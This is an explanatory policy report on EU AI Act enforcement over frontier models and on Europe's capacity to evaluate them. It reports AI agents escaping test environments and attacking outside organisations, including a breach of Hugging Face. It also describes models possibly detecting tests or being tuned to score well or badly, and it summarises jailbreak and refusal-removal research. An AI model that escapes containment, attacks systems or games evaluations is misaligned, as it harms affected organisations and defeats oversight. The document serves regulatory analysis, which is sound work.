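# Whether European regulators can rely on local evaluators to assess foreign frontier AI models

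## Who tests frontier models in Europe, and under which rules

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. One chapter governs the large models behind chatbots, coding tools and AI agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models' developers through its AI Office. The office has sole authority to enforce that chapter, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

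Most of the strongest models come from companies in the United States or China, which largely keep the models, the training records and the staff who know them best outside Europe. The AI Act nevertheless applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission therefore has to judge models that run on computers it does not control. It can read what a company sends, but it needs people who can test the model themselves to check whether that information is correct.

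A local evaluator is an organisation established in an EU member state that tests frontier models. This excludes British, Swiss and American organisations. How far the Commission can rely on a local evaluator's result depends partly on the evaluator's skill, its access to the model, and the legal capacity in which it did the work.

### Models and duties

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other developers can build it into their own products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. *Article 55*, part of an online guide to the Act by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives the GPAI definition alongside the duties for the most powerful models.

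The Act's top tier covers GPAI models with systemic risk. A systemic risk stems from the high-impact capabilities of these models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The effect may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, lists as examples cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

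The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, so only companies with very large computing clusters reach the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. "Frontier model" here means a model in this tier.

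Every provider has the four duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, part of the consolidated law that the Commission publishes online. It must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand this to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
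- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. All providers must cooperate with the Commission.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of frontier models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

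The company that provides a model is thus responsible for evaluating it. Three European organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objected to this dependence on companies in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argued that because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

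### The AI Office, the Code of Practice and the Scientific Panel

The AI Office can request information, evaluate a model, and request that a provider change, restrict or withdraw it. A provider that breaks the rules or fails to comply with these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Office's first tool of choice, with the formal powers kept for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient.

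The Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to frontier models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent provider that has not signed. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies, but it does change how the Commission supervises that provider. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, while other providers must demonstrate an adequate alternative way of complying and can expect more questions.

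The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 to advise the AI Office. The panel's strongest instrument is the "qualified alert", which it may send under the European Commission's *Article 90* if it has grounds to suspect that a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier, or that a GPAI model creates a specific, identifiable risk for the EU as a whole. The alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

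According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. An alert gives the office a reason to investigate but does not establish that the provider is guilty.

### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's methods include question sets, standard benchmarks, simulations, and studies of how much better people perform a task with the model's help.

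To find out for the AI Office whether a model could break into a hospital's computers, testers could build a replica of a hospital network with known weaknesses, instruct the model to steal a marked file, and repeat the attempt a hundred times. Thirty successes would show that the model has some ability to do this, but a complete failure would be much harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, a filter may have stopped the request, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompting, better tools or further training, so that testers can learn something about the model when it fails.

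How far testers can take this depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, much as a paying customer does. With white-box access, they can inspect or change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal states (the values it computes on the way to an answer). In the hospital test, white-box testers could train the refusals away and run the hundred attempts again. They could also search the internal states for signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers use both terms widely, but neither appears in the European Commission's detailed rules for evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation instead lists forms of access ranging from an ordinary programming interface to the weights and system state.

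### Four positions for an outside tester

The same hospital test can have different legal consequences depending on who asked for it. An outsider can test a frontier model from four positions.

| Position | Who engages the tester | Where access comes from |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluator | The provider, usually for a fee | Agreement with the provider |
| Contractor | The AI Office, under a public tender | The public version of the model, or access that the AI Office obtains |
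| Appointed expert | The Commission, under Article 92 | A Commission decision requiring the provider to open the model |
| Uninvited tester | Nobody | The public version of the model, or weights that the provider has published |

Appointed experts have the strongest position. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member-state representatives, to evaluate a GPAI model on either of two grounds. The Office may assess whether the provider complies with the Act if the information already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel, though an alert is not required. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out either kind of evaluation on its behalf.

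The European Commission's *Article 93* governs what the Commission can do with the outcome, and lists three requests it can make to a provider. Under point (a), it can ask for measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the general duties and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. Point (a) does not cover the frontier duties in Article 55. Under point (b), the Commission can ask for measures to mitigate a risk, but only where an Article 92 evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Under point (c), it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

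Point (b) is therefore decisive in the ordinary case, where the Commission wants a company to make a dangerous model safer and the company disagrees. No other kind of test will satisfy point (b). The one exception is when the company itself offers mitigation commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding, and the text does not require an evaluation first.

Point (c) does not mention an evaluation, even though it is the harshest request. It is subject only to the general condition that a request be "necessary and appropriate". A provider facing withdrawal would no doubt argue that taking a model off the market without testing it is neither. Fines for infringing the Act do not formally depend on an Article 92 evaluation either, and neither do the urgent interim measures in the implementing regulation. Those measures require a prima facie finding of an infringement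 and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission could therefore in principle act on other evidence, but it would have to show that the evidence was good enough.

An external evaluator's result is first a part of the provider's own compliance work. The AI Office describes the involvement of such evaluators as a key element in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Some evaluators have employee-like access to internal models, staff and documents over an extended period, which the European Commission's *Call for participants* terms "embedded evaluation". This deeper access does not change the legal category of the result. The result reaches the AI Office through the report that signatories of the Code submit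 on each frontier model, or through a formal request for documents. It may show that the provider met its obligations, or that the provider knew of a danger and released the model anyway, but it cannot by itself support a demand for mitigation under point (b).

The contractor's position is less clear. Outside an Article 92 evaluation, its tests serve the general monitoring of providers that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* sets out, and they can give the AI Office grounds to ask questions or begin an evaluation. The AI Office may also conduct an Article 92 evaluation itself, and the article does not forbid it to use paid technical help. But a provider could then object that the contractor did an expert's work without the vetting that appointed experts undergo. The Commission can avoid this objection because the implementing regulation lets it select appointed experts through public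 procurement. A contractor appointed this way can run the hospital test again, and the new result counts under point (b).

Uninvited testers, such as university groups, nonprofits and security researchers, have no formal standing. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any person or organisation but excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Those go through a separate channel, which the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits to downstream providers, meaning companies that build an AI system on someone else's model. A tester that also sells such a system can use the channel, so a small software firm may be able to complain when a leading research laboratory can't. An anonymous whistleblower tool is also available, but only to people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer.

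The Future of Life Institute suggests another route. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs help with its own tasks. It is still unsettled whether Article 85 covers complaints about models or only about the systems built on them.

An uninvited tester can only try to persuade. It can publish its result or send it to the Scientific Panel, which may take it up in an alert, though nobody outside the panel can demand one. The AI Office can also ask the provider about the result through a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, which covers any information necessary to assess compliance. If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to send such a request for the panel's own work. In each case the published result is only a lead, and if the Commission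 then wants to demand mitigation, someone has to test the model again under Article 92.

### The timetable

Providers have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025 for models they placed on the market from that date, and generally have until 2 August 2027 for older models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission could not compel them to do so until 2 August 2026. The implementing regulation on evaluations and fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

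Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of frontier models. By mid-October, Euronews had covered incidents at AI laboratories in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

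On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The incidents include one in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If the replies are not enough to judge whether the companies complied, the AI Office has the first ground for an evaluation under Article 92.

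## Establishing that EU law covers the model and the conduct

Before the Commission can have a model tested under Article 92, it has to show that the AI Act covers the model. If it also wants to fine the company for its conduct, it has to show that the Act covers that conduct too. It is easy to show that the Act covers most frontier models. Whether it covers the conduct is the central question in the first dispute under the GPAI rules, which concerns AI agents that got out of their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026.

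### Placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act covers a foreign model if a company has placed it on the EU market, regardless of where the servers are. Article 3 defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, mentions programming interfaces, software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this. A company that sells only its own chatbot in the EU has also placed the underlying model on the market.

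The Act reaches foreign AI systems more easily than foreign models. An AI system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Article 2 covers a foreign company's system if people in the EU use the system's output, even if the company never sold the system there. Article 2 has no such clause for models, so harm in Europe does not by itself bring a model under the GPAI rules.

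The Commission has to apply this test to each model separately. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication, tells providers to identify which of their models must already comply and which benefit from the transition period for older models. A company may therefore sell two models through the same interface, one already fully subject to the rules and another that has until August 2027 to comply.

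### A representative in the EU

Article 54 requires a non-EU provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a GPAI model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. Mätzler, whose firm does this work for GPAI providers, reports that the AI Office's first requests showed it expected providers to have a representative by now.

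The AI Act covers a model once the company places it on the EU market, whether or not the company has appointed an authorised representative in the EU. A foreign company without one has breached Article 54 but is still bound by the rest of the Act. The representative mainly gives the Commission a contact in the EU. Article 92 allows either the provider or its representative to supply the information requested, but a representative will rarely hold the model's weights, so it usually cannot give access to the model without the provider's help.

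Article 54 also requires the representative to resign if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, and to tell the AI Office why. The Commission could therefore lose its contact in the EU during a serious conflict.

### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's model for studying language acquisition might qualify, but a model that a company sells or intends to sell does not.

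Article 2(8) is more useful to a frontier company. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market, but it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 3 defines that phrase as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent's accidental escape onto the internet hardly fits this definition, so the Commission needs a different argument to bring such an escape under the Act.

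### Commission or national authority

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the GPAI rules. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products in each member state, supervise most AI systems. The same product can therefore have two supervisors. If an Irish software firm builds a recruitment tool on an American model, the Irish authorities supervise the tool and the Commission supervises the model.

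The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, changed Article 75 to make the Commission solely competent for most AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and for AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office could already supervise systems that shared a developer with their model, but national authorities also had powers over them. A company's own chatbot and the model behind it now come under one supervisor. National authorities remain in charge in excepted areas such as law enforcement, border management and financial services.

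The Omnibus left the European Commission's power to evaluate models unchanged. Article 92 of the Commission's consolidated text still gives that power to the AI Office alone.

A national regulator that needs to know something about a foreign model has a few options:

- It can ask the company that built the system. The Irish firm should be able to hand over the documentation that the model's provider owes it.
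- If it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.
- It can ask the Commission under Article 88 to use its own powers, including evaluation, where the authority needs this for its work.
- It can act against the system. If a system presents a risk, the authority can evaluate it and order the company to fix it or withdraw it.

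The second option will be of little use for some time. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and credit to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts to August 2028. Until these duties apply, authorities will have few high-risk investigations to finish.

A national authority can hire a local evaluator to test the recruitment tool, but it cannot order the American company to give that evaluator access to the model. If the authority suspects that the model is at fault, it has to persuade the AI Office to examine it.

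Other laws give national regulators their own powers. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data after the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order affected the chatbot service, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

### Three cases

An American company that hosts its model in the United States and sells access to European customers through an API is supplying the model for use in the EU, so the Act applies. The company needs an EU representative, and the Commission is the competent authority. It could dispute what its duties require, but would have little chance of showing that it has none. Most of the leading American models are supplied this way.

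It is harder to establish that EU law covers a model the company uses only internally. Recital 97 excludes a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models accordingly treat internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to such a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU. If a company used an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot, the Commission could argue that the model was essential to the chatbot, and the company could answer that engineers would have written the code otherwise. No court has decided the question. Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, which favours the Commission,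 but a recital can only help interpret an article, not extend it.

If the company sells the model elsewhere and withholds it from Europe, the Commission's position is weaker still. The model is not on the EU market, so the company has no duty to give European evaluators access to it, however dangerous it may be. But a limited release to a few selected European customers still counts as supplying the model in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a company clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider.

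The third case is a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download. Offering a free download as part of a commercial activity places the model on the market, and the developer remains the provider when it uploads the weights to another company's platform. Some Chinese developers try to avoid this result. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, although people there can still download the files. Under the guidelines, a European firm that built Hunyuan into a product would probably take over the provider's duties, even though it had no part in training the model and may know little about how it was trained.

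An open-weight model without systemic risk brings few duties. Its provider does not even need a representative if the licence is genuinely free and open-source. Much therefore depends on the 10^25 threshold, which is less easy to reach than the fame of some Chinese models suggests. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters (the weights that the model uses for each piece of text) and 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in the main training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

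6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the threshold. To apply the frontier duties to such a model, the Commission would have to designate it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. Newer models may well exceed the threshold.

Local evaluators can assess open-weight models most easily, because they can download and test them without anyone's permission. However, these models may be the hardest case for the Commission, which could have good evidence about a model whose provider has no office, representative or paying customers in the EU.

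### The dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic

Stanciuc reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Senior Commission officials responded on 31 July that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) notes that both companies had informed EU officials of the incidents.

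The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The article also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some providers did not receive requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*.

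*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports two speeches in which Virkkunen described the requests. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that they covered three topics, the first being security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission is therefore already asking companies about outside testing, though it has not yet ordered any.

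According to the European Commission, the panel met on 9 October specifically to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself. The panel's experts warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the same day that existing EU rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

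By then the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The documents apparently lacked information on effects in the EU and changes in the companies' practices, since the AI Office later asked about both. Its questions covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, not just the incidents already in the news. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the panel contributed questions after 9 October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported a demand for information on that day, so the companies probably received at least two sets of questions.

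The Commission also had a legal reason not to settle for voluntary documents. It must try formal requests under Article 91 before it can evaluate a model to check compliance. Documents that a company volunteers do not meet this requirement, even if they contain too little information.

Lawyers dispute that the Commission can pursue the incidents, because they happened during testing, before the companies had released the models in Europe. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing a model. Scannell added that the law's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, and that it was hard to argue that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

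An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison has little support in the Act's text. The GPAI rules apply when a company places a model on the market, and a company does not supply an agent to anyone when the agent breaks into a server. The Act can also cover a foreign AI system if people in the EU use its output, but Hugging Face did not use the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

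A better argument is that Article 55 covers a frontier model's whole lifecycle. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before release, and for measures throughout the lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines treat the lifecycle as starting with the main training run. A company's duty to notify the Commission arises as soon as it knows that training will take a model over the compute threshold, which can be before release. Article 92 lets the AI Office open a structured dialogue with a company about its internal testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter treats development before release as part of risk management.

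Scannell's side can still answer that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release without making an exception for frontier models, and that Article 55 binds only providers, which by definition have placed a model on the market. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two articles is to treat the Article 55 duty as one that the Commission can enforce only after release. A company that releases a model would then have to be able to show that it dealt properly with the risks of developing it, including the risk of escape. A model that never reaches the EU market would remain exempt. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to reflect a similar reading.

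On this reading, whether the testing exemption applies depends largely on which model escaped. The guidelines treat a model and any later versions the company develops from the same main training run as one model. If the agent ran on an updated version of a model that Europeans could already use, the exemption may not apply, because the company had placed that model on the market before the test. If it ran on a newly trained model, the case for the exemption is much stronger until that model is released.

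Although their duties began earlier, the companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August, when its power to fine GPAI providers took effect. They disclosed the breaches in July, so the Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that the company had still not corrected.

Stanciuc reports that the decision on whether to open formal proceedings may slip to January. Once a frontier model is on the EU market, the AI Office can investigate the systemic risks it poses now, including its tendency to break out of test environments, even if EU law turns out not to cover the July testing. Such an evaluation would not establish what happened during the original incidents, so the Commission also needs the companies' logs and internal reports.

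## Finding evaluators with the skills and resources

If the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic lead to an evaluation, the Commission can assign it to the AI Office's own staff, appoint members of the Scientific Panel or other experts, or pay contractors. Few of the candidates for this work based in Europe have published tests of a frontier model that went beyond what a paying customer could do. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

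### The EU's own staff and advisers

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied with these figures and added that most of the staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

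A unit of 40 people can supervise companies, but it is small for testing their models too. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in August, so the unit has little more than one person per company. Those people presumably also read providers' reports, follow up on incidents and manage contractors. Even the hospital test would need engineers to build the network and the model's tools, and a security specialist to judge what the model did.

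EU staff rules generally require employees to be citizens of a member state. The AI Office therefore can't simply hire an experienced American or British tester, although it can pay that person's employer for the work.

The office has some published experience of testing. In 2025 it took part in an exercise in which an international network of government AI safety institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The testers had only black-box access, even though the weights were public. They mainly learned how much the results depend on translation and on who judges the responses.

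The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's in-house science service. Its best-known work on model evaluation concerns methods. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), JRC researchers reviewed about 100 studies of the weaknesses of standard tests, which they could do without access to any model. Such work can help the AI Office decide which results to believe, but it gives the JRC little practice in eliciting a frontier model's full capabilities.

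The JRC is also due to build a secure testing platform with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, by the end of 2026. Hospitals, power companies and public authorities will use it to find out whether AI helps them defend their networks, bringing their own access keys and paying their own costs. The European Commission states in the action plan that the platform is not meant for checking whether models comply with the AI Act.

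The Scientific Panel has more specialised knowledge. According to the European Commission, the panel members' fields include capability evaluation, cyber offence, provider security, technical safeguards and the measurement of training compute. Most members work in universities, and others come from public bodies, independent research organisations and civil society.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members and requires at least four-fifths of them to be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, the other members of the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of these countries should have one to three members on the panel, if it has suitable applicants.

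On a full panel, four-fifths is 48 people. The current panel has 49 EEA nationals, including at least one from every EU member state. The other 11 members are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians, and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Commission can therefore add only one more expert from outside the EEA, and only if an EEA national leaves.

These rules concern members' nationality and do not require them to work in Europe. Marius Hobbhahn counts as German but co-founded Apollo Research, a British evaluator. Hjalmar Wijk counts as Swedish but has worked at METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California. The panel's European majority is therefore weak evidence of how much expertise is in the EU.

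The panel cannot replace a testing laboratory. Its members serve part-time and in a personal capacity, and they may not delegate their work. For each task, the Commission may appoint one rapporteur and two contributors, and it pays them only if the AI Office requested the task. National authorities can also ask the panel for help.

The regulation allows the Commission to appoint a panel member as an expert under Article 92. That person would bring knowledge but still need software, computing power and colleagues to run the tests.

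### National institutes and independent evaluators

France has the most visible national institute in the EU, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). France set it up in January 2025 as a partnership between existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and the national testing laboratory LNE. INESIA took part in the same ten-language exercise as the AI Office. It can draw on people who already test equipment and investigate cyberattacks for the French state. But it belongs to one member state, and the Commission cannot order it to work on a case.

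SaferAI, a nonprofit in Paris, mostly studies how companies manage risk. In July 2025 it rated the leading developers' risk management from their public documents, and Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. It has also published risk models that turn scores on hacking tests into estimates of the damage attackers could do with AI. The AI Office needs this skill because a test score alone doesn't show whether a risk is systemic. Both kinds of work require only the access that the public has.

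PRISM Eval, a company also in Paris, tests models directly. Its *LLM Robustness Leaderboard v1* (2025) describes an automated tool that combines known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards and adapts based on which combinations work. The tool had a 100% success rate against 37 of 41 models. Because this result didn't distinguish between most of the models, PRISM Eval also estimated how many attempts it took to break each one. The hardest model to break took more than 300 times as many attempts as the easiest.

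This work tested the models' safeguards using black-box access. Getting a model to answer a forbidden question about explosives does not show that the answer would work. The AI Office needs specialists in the dangerous subject to determine whether it would.

Several other European groups have tested well-known models from outside. Giskard, a French company, compared 17 models in English, French and Spanish for false statements, bias and harmful answers. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, worked with ETH Zurich and the Swiss company LatticeFlow on COMPL-AI, a set of tests based on the principles of the AI Act. Of these three, only INSAIT is in the EU, so even this project depended partly on Swiss partners.

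Europe's universities also have people who can work with a model's internals. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and their colleagues attacked open-weight models by changing the numbers that a model converts a prompt into. This removed refusals and recovered some information that developers had tried to delete. The models were far smaller than today's frontier models, but the technique requires the same kind of skill as a white-box evaluation. The researchers' main limitation is that they have had little opportunity to apply such methods to the closed models the Commission is most likely to investigate.

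Few organisations evaluate AI models, even worldwide. The European Commission selected 20 organisations for a July 2026 workshop on the qualifications of external evaluators, partly for their demonstrated experience of high-quality model evaluations. Some of the 20 were probably British or American, which would leave even fewer experienced organisations in the EU.

### The €9 million tender

The AI Office has so far tried to fill the gap mainly by paying for help. In May 2025 it opened a tender worth €9 million, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots, or separate contracts. Five of them cover one type of risk each and buy similar services:

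- workshops with the AI Office to model how a harm could come about and set thresholds for concern
- new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission
- the adaptation of existing public evaluations to the same framework
- a standard procedure and reporting template
- complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming (adversarial testing by experts) and uplift studies of how much a model helps people
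- regular briefings on new models, incidents and testing techniques

The private tools may be the most valuable item, because tests avoid two problems for as long as they stay private. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then give correct answers from memory. A company could also tune a model to do well, or badly, on a test it knows the Commission will use.

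The sixth lot supports the other five with software, help with cloud computing and methods for testing agents, which need a simulated environment to act in. For instance, to run the hospital test a hundred times, the AI Office would need a system that resets the network after each attempt and records everything the agent did.

The budget ceilings in the table come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a 2025 post by a procurement adviser. The sums awarded may be lower.

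| Lot | Ceiling | Known winners | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp | Mostly the US; SaferAI in France, GovAI in the UK |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE | France |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear | Unclear |
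| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unclear | US (FAR.AI) |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford | Mostly the EU, with some British participation |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | Unclear | Unclear |

The lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks depends most clearly on foreign expertise. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, leads the consortium. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will last three years and include threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models. SaferAI, the only local evaluator in the consortium, contributes expertise in risk modelling and AI governance.

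SecureBio, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, will supply the biological tests. It plans to adapt its existing evaluations, write new ones where there are gaps, and compare models' performance with human experts' (SecureBio, 2026). It had already won a contract for such evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

One existing evaluation, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images. When SecureBio and its partners published it in 2025, expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Making such a test takes dozens of virologists who can write questions that are hard to answer by searching online, and who can be trusted with dangerous knowledge. By paying SecureBio, the Commission gets a finished test without having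 to recruit such a group itself.

The cyber lot went to an entirely French consortium. Capgemini leads it, working with LNE and another consultancy, Wavestone (Capgemini, 2026). LNE, a member of INESIA, therefore now works for the Commission under contract. The consortium will model threats, build evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and test models on request. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the consortium aims to standardise tests of whether models can find software flaws and carry out attacks. The article also suggests that this could lead to mandatory audits before release, but Capgemini's announcement does not mention this.

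Capgemini's announcement describes the partners' experience in cybersecurity, AI and compliance but names no earlier evaluation of a frontier model. The partners may still be able to do this work, because it requires many of the same skills as ordinary security testing, where staff break into a client's network to find its weaknesses. However, they will also have to learn elicitation for AI agents, and weak elicitation is a common reason tests underestimate a model's capabilities.

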